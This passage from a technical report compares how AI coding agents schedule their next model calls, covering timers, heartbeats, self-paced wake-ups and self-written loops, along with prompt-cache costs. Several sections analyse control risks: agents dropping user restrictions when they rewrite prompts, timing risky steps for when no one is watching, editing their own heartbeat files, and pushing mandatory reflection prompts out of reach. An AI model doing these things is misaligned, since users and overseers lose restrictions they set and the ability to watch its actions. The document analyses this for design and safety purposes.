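3. The model ends its turn, and Claude Code prints the delay and the reason.
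4. After 270 seconds, Claude Code sends the prompt, and the model goes through the first three steps again.
5. At the second wake-up, nine minutes after the start, `check_build` returns "passed". The model reports the result and ends the loop.

Anthropic instructs the model to pass the user's `/loop` text back word for word each time, so that the next run continues the same task. If the harness has summarized the conversation during a long wait, this also puts the exact request back at the end of the input. But the `prompt` field accepts any text, so the copy is exact only if the model follows the instruction. If the model shortened the request to "check the build", the next run would start from the shortened version.

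The user can also type `/loop` with no task. The model then passes a fixed placeholder in the `prompt` field, and Claude Code replaces it with stored instructions when the wake-up fires. By default, these tell the model to continue any unfinished work, then look after the current code change, and then search for bugs or simplify code if nothing else is pending. The model must not start new projects, and it may delete or publish things only to continue something the user has already authorized.

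A user can replace these instructions with a file called `loop.md`. Edits take effect at the next run, so the user can change the text of a wake-up that the model has already scheduled.

The `reason` and `noop` fields help a user who returns after an hour see what the agent has been doing. They don't affect when the model runs. Anthropic asks for specific reasons, such as "watching CI run" rather than "waiting" (CI, or continuous integration, means automatic builds and tests). The model judges whether anything has changed, so if it wrongly sets `noop` to true, a useful result could be hidden among the collapsed checks.

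### Why the delay depends on the prompt cache

Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes, and a wake-up costs more after it expires. At the prices Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5, a wake-up in a 100,000-token conversation costs $0.022 before the cache expires and $0.55 afterward, 25 times as much.

These prices include a 10 percent surcharge for using the model through Amazon's cloud. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists the prices without the surcharge as $0.20 per million tokens to read from the cache and $5.00 to write to it, which gives the same ratio. For the larger Claude Fable 5.2, it lists $0.20 and $10.00, so a cache miss costs 50 times as much as a hit.

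Each read also restarts the cache's five-minute lifetime, so a loop that wakes often enough can keep its conversation cached. Anthropic therefore recommends delays of 60 to 270 seconds for watching something actively changing, and 1,200 seconds or more when there is no point in checking sooner. It warns the model against choosing 300 seconds, which is just long enough to lose the cache but too short to save many wake-ups.

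The tool's description illustrates this with a CI run that takes about eight minutes, as long as the build in this example. The table below compares four delays for a 100,000-token conversation that is cached when the wait begins. It excludes output and the small amount of text each check adds.

| Delay | Wake-ups | Cost with one call each | Cost with three calls each | Developer's wait after the build ends |
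|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 8 | $0.18 | $0.53 | None |
| 270 seconds | 2 | $0.04 | $0.13 | 1 minute |
| 300 seconds | 2 | $1.10 | $1.19 | 2 minutes |
| 1,200 seconds | 1 | $0.55 | $0.59 | 12 minutes |

The column for one call shows the minimum cost. Each wake-up starts a turn, in which the model normally needs one call to run `check_build`, another to schedule the next wake-up and a third to end the turn. The second and third calls follow within seconds and read the conversation from the cache, so they cost $0.022 each. They triple the cost of the short delays and add little to the long ones, but 270 seconds is still the cheapest delay by a wide margin.

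The model can also vary the delay from one wake-up to the next. If it knew from earlier builds that this one would take eight minutes, it could wait 270 seconds and then 210. This would cost the same as two waits of 270 seconds, but the developer would get the result as soon as the build ended.

The cost given for a 300-second wait may be an overestimate. In *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, Khailo (2026) measured how long providers keep a cached prompt. In each trial, Khailo sent a long prompt, waited, sent it again and recorded how much came from the cache. With Anthropic, the prompt was still cached after 300 seconds in all 48 trials, but it was gone after 360.

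Two wake-ups exactly 300 seconds apart might therefore cost only $0.04. But the harness needs time to start the turn and send the request, and a few seconds' delay could push the call past the limit. A wait of 270 seconds leaves a 30-second margin.

Khailo also calculated how long it is worth keeping a conversation in the cache by resending it at intervals, a practice called *keepalive*. Let τ be the interval between requests, *r* the price of reading the conversation from the cache and *w* the price of writing it again. A pause of length *I* costs (*I*/τ + 1)*r* with keepalives and *w* without them, so keepalives are cheaper when *I* < τ(*w*/*r* − 1).

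At July 2026 prices, a write cost 12.5 times as much as a read, so the limit was about 46 minutes with an interval of 240 seconds. Park and colleagues paid 25 times as much for a write as for a read, which raises the limit to 96 minutes.

This weakens the case for Anthropic's advice to use delays of 1,200 to 1,800 seconds when a loop has nothing particular to watch. The advice is partly meant to avoid rereading the conversation a dozen times an hour unnecessarily. But at one call per wake-up, waking every 270 seconds costs about $0.29 an hour, while waking every 1,800 seconds costs $1.10. At three calls per wake-up, the shorter delay costs $0.86 an hour and the longer one $1.19. The longer delay becomes cheaper only if the model generates more than about 1,400 tokens of output at each wake-up.

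Frequent checks do lengthen the conversation and use computing capacity to find out that nothing has happened. These are good reasons for a long delay, but the short delay is better on input price alone.

The thresholds are also based on the five-minute cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a one-hour cache that costs twice the normal input price to write. At the prices Park and colleagues paid, writing 100,000 tokens to this cache would cost $0.88. A wake-up twenty minutes later would cost $0.022 instead of $0.55.

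### Work that triggers its own wake-up

The developer started the build outside Claude Code, so the harness can't detect when it ends. If the model had started it as a background command, the command's exit would trigger the next call. For background commands, Anthropic instructs the model to schedule one long wake-up as a fallback, at least 1,200 seconds away, instead of a series of short ones.

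If the build ends normally, the model can report the result and cancel the fallback. If the build hangs, the fallback calls the model after twenty minutes, and the model can stop the build or alert the developer.

For work that the harness can't track, such as a CI run on another company's servers, Anthropic tells the model to match the delay to how fast the state of that work changes. The model may also have a tool called Monitor, which runs a script in the background and sends each line of its output to the model. Anthropic says this is often faster and cheaper than repeating a prompt at intervals.

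Polling for tracked work can save money at current prices, although Anthropic calls it "wasted" in its description of `ScheduleWakeup`. If a build exits after eight minutes, the five-minute cache has expired, and the model's next call costs $0.55 for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A wake-up after 270 seconds would find nothing new, but it would keep the conversation in the cache until the build exits 210 seconds later. Even if the model made three calls at the wake-up, the total would be about $0.09.

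A harness can get the same saving without involving the model in the decision. Khailo added keepalives to an agent harness called pi, which sends them only while a tool is running and requests as little output as possible. In a test with a 30-minute pause, sending keepalives every 240 seconds cut the cost of the whole sequence by a factor of 1.56 on Anthropic's service. When the interval was longer than the cache's lifetime, each keepalive rewrote the expired conversation to the cache, and the cost rose to $1.33, from $0.33 without keepalives.

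### Other ways for a model to schedule calls

Claude Code has `ScheduleWakeup` for self-paced loops and `CronCreate` for scheduling tasks by the clock. Letta Code has a `Wake` tool for "timed follow-ups", according to Letta's *Changelog*. Docker offers agents a similar tool, `create_schedule`. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes a self-paced mode for Hermes Agent, in which the harness chooses the delay.

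| Tool or mode | Who sets the time | Who writes the text | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ScheduleWakeup` | The model, before each run | The user, with the model copying it | Anthropic sets 60 to 3,600 seconds |
| `CronCreate` | The model, often at the user's request | The user or the model | Anthropic sets one-minute steps and a maximum of 50 tasks per session |
| `Wake` in Letta Code | The model | The model | Letta's release notes give none |
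| `create_schedule` in Docker | The model, often at the user's request | The model | Docker sets a one-minute minimum for recurring tasks |
| Self-paced loop in Hermes | The harness | The user | The user can change the default range of 60 to 900 seconds |

`CronCreate` uses the notation of cron, a scheduling program. Five fields give the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, so `3 9 * * *` means 9:03 every morning. The model can also create one-time tasks. When a developer in an ordinary session asks for a reminder in plain language, the model creates a task that runs once and then deletes itself. A one-time task would also let the model check the build a few minutes later without a `/loop` command.

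After one call to `CronCreate`, a recurring task continues without further requests from the model and can produce hundreds of turns before it expires after seven days. Each call to `ScheduleWakeup` produces only one turn. A forgotten recurring task therefore keeps calling the model, although the model has tools to list and delete its tasks. Claude Code restores recurring tasks when the user resumes a closed session, but not a self-paced loop.

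The model doesn't fully control when a task runs. Claude Code delays recurring tasks by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes, so that many sessions don't call Anthropic's servers at the same moment. A task scheduled for 7 and 37 minutes past each hour might run at 21 and 51 minutes past. A one-time task set for the hour or half hour can run up to 90 seconds early.

Tasks that run every five minutes are an exception. Claude Code starts each run 15 seconds sooner, because a run exactly five minutes after the last one would miss the cache.

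#### Letta Code, Amp and Docker

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects for personal agents, including Letta Code. They found that `Wake` stores a prompt for later and that separate scheduling code starts the turn. Letta's instructions also require the agent to schedule a future call for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn. A model that follows them won't promise to check a build again and then end its turn without scheduling the check. But the requirement is part of a prompt, so a model can fail to follow it. Feng and colleagues distinguish such instructions from limits that code enforces.

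Agents can also create their own entries in Letta Code's general scheduler. According to Letta's *Schedules*, each run starts a new conversation by default, which keeps repeated checks from filling up the main one. Starting a new conversation can make a late wake-up much cheaper. On Claude Opus 5.5, writing the first 10,000 tokens of a new conversation to the cache would cost about $0.055, a tenth of the price for 100,000 tokens.

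The new conversation lacks the earlier messages, so a prompt such as "check it again" would be useless unless the agent's memory held the missing details. The model would have to name the build and include the developer's request in the prompt, or send the run to the current conversation instead.

Amp, another coding agent, wakes in the existing conversation with its saved prompt and all of its earlier context, according to Amp's *Right on Schedule*. In one example, a user asks it to merge a code change and send a reminder two days later to clean up. By then a five-minute or one-hour cache would have expired, so the agent would have to process the whole conversation again to send a short reminder.

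Letta keeps cloud schedules on its own servers, where they fire whether or not the user has Letta Code open, but a run fails if it needs a particular computer that is offline. A local schedule fires only while a Letta Code session is active, and Letta Code may mark a one-time task as missed if it is more than five minutes overdue.

In Docker's scheduler, the model supplies both the prompt and the time, for example `every:15m`. Docker rejects recurring intervals shorter than a minute, because a model that wrote `every:1s` instead of `every:1h` would otherwise start a very expensive loop. Rejecting the request gives the model a chance to correct the error. In a self-paced loop, Claude Code would instead raise such a delay to 60 seconds, and the agent would wake 60 times as often as intended.

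Docker has no minimum for one-time schedules because each fires only once. In principle, a model could get around the limit by scheduling another one-time call at the end of every run. This would not work with `ScheduleWakeup`, whose minimum applies to every wake-up.

#### Hermes Agent's self-paced mode

In Hermes, the user writes the prompt and the model has no field for a delay. The harness starts with a gap of one minute between wake-ups and compares each reply with the previous one, without another model call. If they match, it doubles the gap, up to a limit of fifteen minutes. If the reply has changed, it resets the gap to one minute.

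For the eight-minute build, the first run starts immediately. If every reply is the same until the build ends, later runs start at about 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. The developer gets the result seven minutes after the build finishes, compared with one minute for the two 270-second wake-ups in Claude Code. The final eight-minute gap would also outlast Anthropic's default cache. A user who knows roughly how long the build takes can lower the maximum gap in the settings file, but the model can't do this through the loop.

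The model can still affect the timing through the wording of its replies, because the comparison ignores timestamps but not other changes in the text. The gaps between calls grow if the model replies "The build is still running" every time, but the harness keeps calling it once a minute if it phrases the same report differently at each check.

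## Loops driven by timers, events and scripts

In an *externally driven loop*, a timer, event or script makes the next call whether or not the model's last output asked for one, even if that output was empty. A self-paced loop in Claude Code, by contrast, ends when the model stops scheduling wake-ups.

AutoGPT also calls the model again after an empty reply, but the model can end the run with `task_complete`. In an externally driven loop, the model can end each turn, but it can't stop further calls unless it has a tool for changing the timer or script that triggers them.

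### OpenClaw's heartbeat

The heartbeat that OpenClaw documented in July 2026 works roughly like this:

```
1  every 30 minutes:
2      if outside_active_hours() or busy() or checklist_empty(): skip or postpone
3      reply = run_turn(heartbeat_prompt)     # one or more model calls
4      if not is_acknowledgment(reply): deliver(reply)
```

The default interval is 30 minutes, or one hour if OpenClaw connects to Anthropic with a login token. The turn runs in the agent's main session, so the model receives the earlier conversation along with the heartbeat prompt. The prompt tells the model to read a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, follow it strictly, and not infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply `HEARTBEAT_OK`.

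`HEARTBEAT.md` is a short checklist in the agent's workspace. In OpenClaw's example, the agent checks the user's inboxes for anything urgent and, if a task is blocked, writes down what is missing. The user can edit the file or ask the agent to edit it.

The harness suppresses a reply that begins or ends with `HEARTBEAT_OK` if no more than 300 characters remain after it removes the code. This covers replies where the model adds a polite sentence, but it can also hide a result. If the model wrote "The build failed. HEARTBEAT_OK", the harness would drop the whole message. OpenClaw therefore instructs models to leave the code out of alerts.

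The reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` affects only line 4. It ends the turn without posting a message to the chat, but the timer starts another turn half an hour later. A model that gave this reply to every heartbeat for a week would run at least 336 times.

These quiet turns can be expensive. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat in the main session sends about 100,000 tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5 with a five-minute cache, each heartbeat would cost at least $0.55, which adds up to about $26 a day. OpenClaw can instead start each heartbeat in a fresh session of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, which would cost at most about $1.30 a day.

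The harness can also skip a heartbeat, without calling the model, if it falls outside the hours the user has set or if `HEARTBEAT.md` contains only blank lines, headings or empty checklist items. If the file doesn't exist, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do.

### Cron jobs and the end of the separate heartbeat

OpenClaw also has cron jobs, later renamed automations. They run inside the Gateway, OpenClaw's long-running server program, and "not inside the model", according to OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*. The Gateway saves the jobs to disk, so they survive a restart.

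A cron job differs from a heartbeat mainly in its timing and in the text the model receives. OpenClaw's *Automation*, a guide from August 2026, recommends a cron job for a report due at exactly 9 a.m. and a heartbeat for checks that can run at approximate times. A cron job can start a fresh session with its own instructions, while a heartbeat normally combines several checks in one turn that includes the full conversation. In both cases, the scheduler makes the call without a request from the model.

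The distinction didn't last long. The August guide suggested a heartbeat for checking an inbox every 30 minutes. By October, OpenClaw recommended a separate job for this, with its own schedule and history, and the same scheduler ran both kinds of task. In late November, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* described the heartbeat as an ordinary job named "Proactive check". It still runs every 30 minutes by default in the main conversation. The agent now stays silent by replying `NO_REPLY`, which still leaves the schedule unchanged. The checklist has moved from `HEARTBEAT.md` to notes attached to the job.

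An agent may still make calls that the user didn't request after the timer is turned off. In the October version of OpenClaw, an interval of `0m` disables only the regular heartbeat. A background command can still start a turn when it finishes, unless the user also turns off completion notifications.

### Timers that wait for the current turn

Claude Code's `/loop` command runs a task on an external timer when the user supplies an interval. If the user types `/loop 5m` and a task, Anthropic's harness converts the interval to a cron expression and schedules a recurring job. The harness changes intervals that don't fit cron's regular steps, such as 7 or 90 minutes, and the model tells the user the new interval.

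If the model spends twenty minutes on another request, four runs of a five-minute loop may come due, but the harness sends the prompt only once, when the turn ends. The model can therefore delay a run by continuing to work, but it can't cancel the loop this way. A five-minute loop could run about 2,000 times before it expires after seven days.

The `/heartbeat` command in Nous Research's Hermes Agent follows similar rules. A session can have one heartbeat, with an interval of at least a minute, and any waiting user message takes priority over it. The user can pause the heartbeat or remove it with `/heartbeat clear`.

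Nous Research also instructs the model in the prompt to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. This is meant to prevent busywork, because the timer creates a turn even when there is no task, and a model trained to be useful may invent one.

### Events

An event trigger calls the model when something happens, such as a background command finishing or a message arriving from another service, so it makes no calls during quiet periods. For example, Anthropic's *Channels* feature lets a CI server report a failed build directly to a Claude Code session, and Anthropic's cloud tasks can start in response to GitHub events.

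A background command is a borderline case. If the model started the command, it helped cause its own next call, even if its last reply requested nothing. In the next turn, the model can start another command, which triggers another turn when it finishes, so the chain can continue without a timer. For some events of this kind, OpenClaw's October version requires at least 30 seconds between turns.

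OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes three other ways to start a turn from an event:

- An `on-exit` job runs once when a chosen command exits.
- A `stream` job watches the output of a long-running program and can pass on only the lines that match a pattern, such as those reporting a failure.
- A *condition watcher* runs a small script on a schedule and calls the model only if the script returns `fire: true`.

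The condition watcher combines a timer with an event. The timer runs a script as often as every 30 seconds, and the script determines whether the model needs to run. The script can save a small amount of data between checks to compare the current status with the previous one.

OpenClaw's example watches the automatic checks on a code change and calls the model when their status differs from the saved value. No value exists when it first reads the status, so it would call the model immediately to report a change from "unknown". OpenClaw also offers a setting that disables the job after its first successful run. With that setting, the example would stop watching before the checks had finished.

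A script can also fail silently. OpenClaw warns that a watcher which produces nothing when its check fails or times out "looks healthy while broken". A model called by an ordinary timer might notice and report the error, but a condition watcher won't call the model unless its script treats the error as a reason to do so.

### The Ralph loop

An externally driven loop doesn't need a scheduler. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, describes a technique that in its simplest form is one line of shell script:

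```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop has no stop condition. The shell sends the contents of `PROMPT.md` to Claude Code, waits for the program to exit, and sends the same file again. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates the original command to July 2025, when it used Amp instead of Claude Code. Huntley named the technique after a character in *The Simpsons*.

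Within each run, the coding agent uses its ordinary tool-calling loop, and the model decides how long the run lasts. When the model ends its turn, the program exits and the shell starts the next run, whether the model has finished all the work or only a small part of it.

Each run starts with an empty conversation. The next run knows about earlier ones only through the files they left behind. In Huntley's project, a new programming language called CURSED, these included:

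- the specifications, with one topic per file;
- `fix_plan.md`, a list of remaining work in order of priority;
- `AGENT.md`, which explains how to build and run the project;
- the source code and its tests, with comments on why each test matters;
- the history of changes in Git, the version-control system.

Huntley asks the model to explain the tests because later runs won't have the reasoning behind them. In the prompt, he also tells it to work on one item, run the relevant tests, update the plan and commit the changes. He relaxed the one-item limit as the project progressed, and the later prompt he prints allows ten.

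Starting again each time keeps the conversation short. Huntley puts the usable context at about 170,000 tokens and finds that results get worse as it fills. The model must reread the plan and specifications in every run, which he considers wasteful but accepts.

Errors in the files also carry over. Huntley noticed only after a month that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which had wasted a lot of time. The model also sometimes missed an existing feature when it searched the code and implemented it again, so he added an instruction not to assume that something was missing.

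The loop keeps running when the to-do list is empty. Huntley then stops it, runs a different prompt to write a new list, and switches back to the building prompt. He has also thrown the list away several times when the work went off track. Sometimes he woke up to code that didn't compile and had to choose between discarding the changes and writing new prompts to fix the code.

The original Ralph command starts another agent run even if every test passed. Its prompt asks the model to run tests, but the shell never receives the results. DreamHost describes Ralph as running an agent until a test or another automatic check passes, which isn't true of the original command. Later versions added stop conditions.

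Huntley's account is evidence that Ralph can produce a large amount of software, but not that it can do so unattended. He describes watching the output for bad behavior, then changing the prompt. He expected Ralph to get a new project about 90 percent complete and said he would not use it on an existing codebase.

### A clock for "thinking"

Some researchers use a timer to give an agent something like spontaneous thought. *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) proposes a system that chooses a mental activity at each clock tick. The activities include planning, recalling past events, and a "dream" mode for reorganizing memories when there is no outside work.

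The ticks come at times *t*ₖ = *k*Δ*t*, where Δ*t* is the interval and *k* counts the ticks. At each tick, the scheduler combines information about the system and its environment into a state **s**ₖ. It then applies a learned rule π to choose the activity *a*ₖ = π(**s**ₖ; Θ), where Θ is the set of adjustable parameters of the rule.

Su describes the result as "self-initiated thinking". The system chooses what to think about, and it may do so when no user has written to it, but the clock starts the process. If the scheduler chose to rest at one tick, the next tick would still come after Δ*t*. Su also allows the interval to adapt, but the formula uses a fixed one.

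Su wants the system to learn or replace nearly all of its routines. Only the "meta-loop", which selects prompts, sends them to the language model and collects the outputs, must stay unchanged. The model could therefore revise how it chooses its activities without gaining control over the code that calls it.

The experiments didn't test this arrangement with a language model. Su trained a small neural network on 1,800 simulated days, with one activity per hour. Simple rules generated the data, for example by making rest more likely at night. The network had to predict each day's activities from the previous three days.

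On 270 test days, the network used all six activities and closely matched their overall variety, with an entropy of 2.31 bits compared with 2.35 in the data. Entropy measures how evenly the activities are spread, so this doesn't show that the network timed them correctly. Su then added a seventh activity, which the simulation allowed only around midday on hot, sunny days. In Su's example, the activity occurred at noon, but the network predicted it for 4 p.m.

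Su calls this a minor timing error, but timing is what the scheduler is supposed to learn. The experiments show that a network can partly imitate an artificial timetable, but not whether calling a language model on a timer improves its work.

### The build under a timer and an event trigger

Suppose the developer asks an OpenClaw agent with the July heartbeat to watch the eight-minute build. The model calls `check_build`, gets "running" and ends its turn. At the next heartbeat, the model may not check the build, because the heartbeat prompt includes an instruction not to pick up old tasks from the chat. The model therefore has to add the request to `HEARTBEAT.md` before it ends the first turn.

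The timer doesn't start when the build does, so the next tick could come at any point in the following 30 minutes. There is about a 27 percent chance that it comes during the build, in which case the model finds the build still running, replies `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and doesn't check again for half an hour. On average, the developer waits 15 minutes after the build ends.

Even then, the report may not reach the developer, because the July version sent heartbeat messages to an outside chat only if the user had chosen a destination. After reporting the result, the model also has to remove the request from the checklist, or later heartbeats will keep checking the finished build.

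A condition watcher avoids most of these delays. Its script calls the build service every 30 seconds and starts a model turn when the status is "passed" or "failed". The model doesn't run during the build, and the turn starts within about 30 seconds of the build ending.

The table compares these methods with the fixed-interval commands in Claude Code and Hermes Agent. It counts only the scheduled turns of an agent that has no other work.

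| Method | Turns while the build is running | Wait after the build ends | If the build hangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw heartbeat, 30 minutes | None or one | Up to 30 minutes | The model checks every 30 minutes |
| Claude Code, `/loop 5m` | One or two | Up to 5 minutes | The model checks every 5 minutes for seven days |
| Hermes, `/heartbeat every 15m` | None | 7 minutes | The model checks every 15 minutes |
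| OpenClaw condition watcher, 30 seconds | None | About 30 seconds or less | The model never runs, unless the script has a time limit |

A timer eventually gives the model a chance to notice a hung build. The condition watcher needs a rule to detect this, such as saving the time of the first check and firing if the build is still running 20 minutes later.

If the developer wants only "passed" or "failed", the task doesn't need a model after the first turn. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a mode in which Hermes runs a script on a schedule and delivers its output without calling a model. A model call is useful if the build fails and the developer wants an explanation.

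## What differs when the model, and not a timer, asks for the next call

An agent can watch a build by running on a timer or by scheduling its own wake-ups, and the developer may receive the same message either way. This suggests that it makes no difference whether the timer or the model triggers the next call.

### The argument that nothing differs

The argument has three premises:

1. A fast enough timer can reproduce any schedule that a model would request. If the timer ticks every Δ seconds and the model would have requested a call at time *t*, a tick comes at *t* or less than Δ seconds later.
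2. At every other tick, the model can reply that there is nothing to do.
3. Each call depends only on its input, because the model keeps no memory of earlier calls.

If the premises hold, the same input at the same moment produces the same range of outputs, whatever caused the call. The agent then does the same things at the same times, so letting the model request its own calls adds nothing.

For the eight-minute build, a model in a self-paced loop might schedule wake-ups at 4.5 and 9 minutes. A 30-second timer would call the model 18 times in those nine minutes, including at 4.5 and 9 minutes. If the model replies "nothing to do" to the other 16 calls, the developer gets the same report at the same time as with the self-paced loop.

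A timer can make the same calls that a model would request. This is true even of MemGPT's heartbeat flag, which triggers the next call immediately, because a loop with no delay can do the same. AutoGPT's continuous mode is such a loop, and the model can reply with the `do_nothing` command when it has no action to take.

The premise about idle replies assumes that the model can do the scheduler's work as well as choose a wake-up time. To stay idle at four minutes and check the build at 4.5 minutes, the model needs the current time and its earlier plan in the input. It has to write the plan down and follow it through eight idle calls.

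Each call depends only on its input, but the timer changes that input. By the 4.5-minute check, the conversation contains eight extra prompts and replies, unless the harness removes them.

A model can also imitate a timer by requesting another call with the same delay at the end of every turn, but this works only until the model omits a request.

### When the model is silent

When the model has to request each call, the loop ends the first time its output contains no request, whereas a timer would make the next call anyway. If a model omitted the request in 1 percent of runs, a loop that wakes every half hour would have about a 3 percent chance of lasting a week, or 336 runs.

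Anthropic's Claude Code reduces this risk. If a run in a self-paced loop ends without scheduling another or stopping the loop, Claude Code adds one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later. If the fallback run doesn't schedule another either, the loop ends. If omissions were independent, the loop's chance of lasting the week would rise to about 97 percent.

This difference affects safety because a model may not ask for another call when something has gone wrong. That limits the harm if the agent has misunderstood its task and is sending incorrect emails. But it increases the harm if the agent is watching a server for failures, because people may rely on it without knowing that it has stopped.

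A model that always requests another call can keep an agent running as long as a timer can. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, similarly argues that what matters in any loop is whether an effective limit covers the path back to the next call.

### Who chooses the time

With a 30-second timer, the model can effectively choose when to act, since it can let ticks pass without acting. Most people set slower timers, which restrict the model more. A half-hourly heartbeat in OpenClaw starts at most 48 turns a day, whatever the model writes, while the minimum delay in Claude Code's `ScheduleWakeup` would allow up to 1,440.

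A slow timer also lets the user know when the agent will run. A model that chooses its own times could schedule a risky step for the middle of the night, perhaps only because the servers are quiet then. This matters for safety if the agent can do things a person would want to watch. For an agent that only reads a build's status, a badly chosen time costs some money or keeps the developer waiting.

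### Who writes the next prompt

A timer usually sends the same user-written text each time. If the model writes the text, it can leave out part of the user's request. For example, a developer might ask an agent to watch a build and not restart it without permission. When the model schedules the next run, it might shorten this to "watch the build and fix any problems".

Little harm follows if the original request is still in the conversation. But if the harness has summarized the conversation, or the run starts a new one, the model may have only the shortened request, which lacks the restriction. The model would then copy that version into later wake-ups and the restriction would be permanently lost, which is a safety problem even if the wake-ups are perfectly timed.

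A call's instructions and its timing can come from different sources. In Claude Code, the model can schedule a wake-up with instructions the user wrote, while in OpenClaw, a timer can deliver instructions the model wrote.

### What the idle calls cost and leave behind

Each call in a cached 100,000-token conversation costs $0.022 at the prices Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5. The 30-second timer would need about 20 calls to watch the build, one for each of the 16 idle ticks and two for each check. Those calls would cost $0.44, compared with $0.13 for the self-paced loop. Over a full day, the timer would make at least 2,880 calls and cost at least $63, while hourly wake-ups with three calls each would cost about $14.

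Idle calls also lengthen the conversation. If each adds 100 tokens, 2,880 calls in a day add 288,000. The user may not see this, because OpenClaw's web interface hides quiet heartbeats that can remain in the transcript.

These mainly affect cost, but they can also affect safety. A conversation full of idle replies needs summarizing sooner, and the summary may omit an instruction. Each idle call also gives the model a chance to do something unnecessary. If it did so in 1 percent of idle calls, the 16 idle calls during the build would have about a 15 percent chance of including at least one unnecessary action.

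### An agent that can edit HEARTBEAT.md

OpenClaw's July heartbeat came from a timer, but the model could influence it by editing `HEARTBEAT.md`. Besides a checklist, the file could contain a list of tasks, each with its own interval and prompt. OpenClaw's example has an inbox check every 30 minutes and a calendar check every two hours. At each tick, the harness included only the tasks that were due and skipped the model call if none were due.

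The user can add a standing instruction to the heartbeat prompt telling the agent to improve the file when it becomes stale. The agent may also be able to edit the file without being asked, because it is an ordinary file in the agent's workspace. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, which describes the research group's own agents, states that they can read, edit and extend any of the text files that shape their behavior.

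An agent that edits this file can write its own future prompts. It can also space out its calls, but it can't make the timer fire more often. It can stop the heartbeats by emptying the file, but not by deleting it.

By October, OpenClaw had mostly separated the model's heartbeat notes from the schedule. The model can replace its notes for future heartbeats during a heartbeat turn, but the harness no longer reads intervals from them. To change when a recurring task runs, the model has to use the automations tool. However, the harness still skips the heartbeat if the notes exist but are effectively empty.

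### CORAL's adjustable reflections

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe a system in which coding agents work for hours on problems such as making a program run faster. The agents submit solutions to an automatic evaluator and share notes about what they have learned. CORAL uses "heartbeat" for prompts that interrupt this work, usually after a set number of evaluations:

| Prompt | Default trigger | What the agent has to do |
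|---|---|---|
| Reflect | After each of its own evaluations | Write a note about what worked and why |
| Consolidate | After every ten evaluations by all agents | Combine the shared notes |
| Pivot | After five of its own evaluations without improvement | Try a fundamentally different approach |

The manager, a program that supervises the agents, checks for new evaluations every five seconds. When a prompt is due, the manager interrupts the agent, saves the session, and resumes it with the latest score and the new instructions.

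Agents can change these settings while they work. An agent that finds reflection after every evaluation too frequent can set `every=3`, which would reduce reflections in a run of 56 evaluations from 56 to 18. Agents can also add their own prompts, but they can't delete the ones for reflecting and consolidating.

This protection may be weaker than it looks. Qu and colleagues don't mention a maximum interval. If there is none, an agent could keep the reflection prompt but schedule it for every 1,000 evaluations, in which case it would never appear in a run of ordinary length. Even with the default settings, the agent has some control over the timing because it decides when to submit a solution.

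The agent can influence when it has to reflect, and partly what it reads at that point, but it can't decide whether its run continues. If its process crashes or reaches its turn limit, the manager detects this within five seconds and restarts it.

CORAL outperformed earlier systems on many of its tasks, but this isn't evidence that agents should set their own intervals. The experiments generally started with the default settings. Qu and colleagues tested removing shared knowledge and cooperation between agents, but they didn't test removing the heartbeats or fixing their intervals.

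### Self-Programmed Execution

In the systems above, a developer wrote the loop and the model could adjust parts of it. In O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, the model writes the loop as well. Its output is a program, and the harness runs it. To continue, the program makes a self-call:

```
self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))
```

Here `prefix` is the text for the next model call. `complete` runs the model on that text, and `eval` runs the output as the next program. If a program finishes without a self-call, the agent stops.

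O'Connor defines the difference from an ordinary loop mathematically. A function *h*(*x*, *c*) takes the agent's current state *x* and the model's output *c* and gives the next state, unless the agent halts or the computation never finishes. Roughly, the harness has a fixed policy if there are states that no output can reach. In a simple tool-calling loop, for instance, no output can remove an earlier message from the next prompt. In a *self-programmed* state, the model can reach any state in a copy of the whole system by choosing the right output. O'Connor proves that calling the model and running its output as a program creates such a state.

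Each program normally begins with the text of the previous one, so running it from the start would repeat the old self-call and trap the agent in a loop. O'Connor's programming language, SPELL, avoids this by letting only the last expression in a program call tools or the model.

O'Connor accepts a version of the equivalence argument. A developer could write any loop the model writes, and the model could write any computable loop a developer has fixed in advance. The difference is who is responsible for the loop. An outside program still has to run the model's code, and the user chooses the first program and the functions available to the agent. The user can also put the whole agent inside another program, such as one that runs tests after the agent finishes.

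In O'Connor's experiments, the models mostly wrote ordinary loops with one self-call per turn. They made much more use of their control over the text. On 300 programming tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 171 with SPELL, using 51 million tokens, and 172 with Codex, using 156 million. It used fewer tokens with SPELL at least partly because it removed old tool results from its input, as O'Connor's instructions had encouraged it to do.

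The model could write more unusual loops when a task required them. It succeeded in 19 of 24 trials across three games, including one in which a sentence passed through a series of model calls that each rephrased it. No model had been trained to use SPELL, so the results are weak evidence of which loops a trained model would choose.

### Control in parts

A model can control one part of the next call without controlling the others, so these cases don't divide neatly into model-controlled and timer-controlled loops.

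| System | If the model requests nothing | What sets the time | Who writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | The turn ends, unless the tool failed | The harness calls immediately | The harness, which adds the tool's result |
| Claude Code, self-paced loop | One fallback wake-up, then the loop ends | The model, from 1 to 60 minutes | The user, with the model copying it |
| OpenClaw, July heartbeat | The timer continues | The user's timer, with task intervals the model can edit | The user or the model |
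| CORAL | The manager restarts the agent after an unexpected exit | The number of evaluations, with intervals the agent can edit | The developers, with additions by the agent |
| Self-Programmed Execution | The program ends | The model's program | The model's program |

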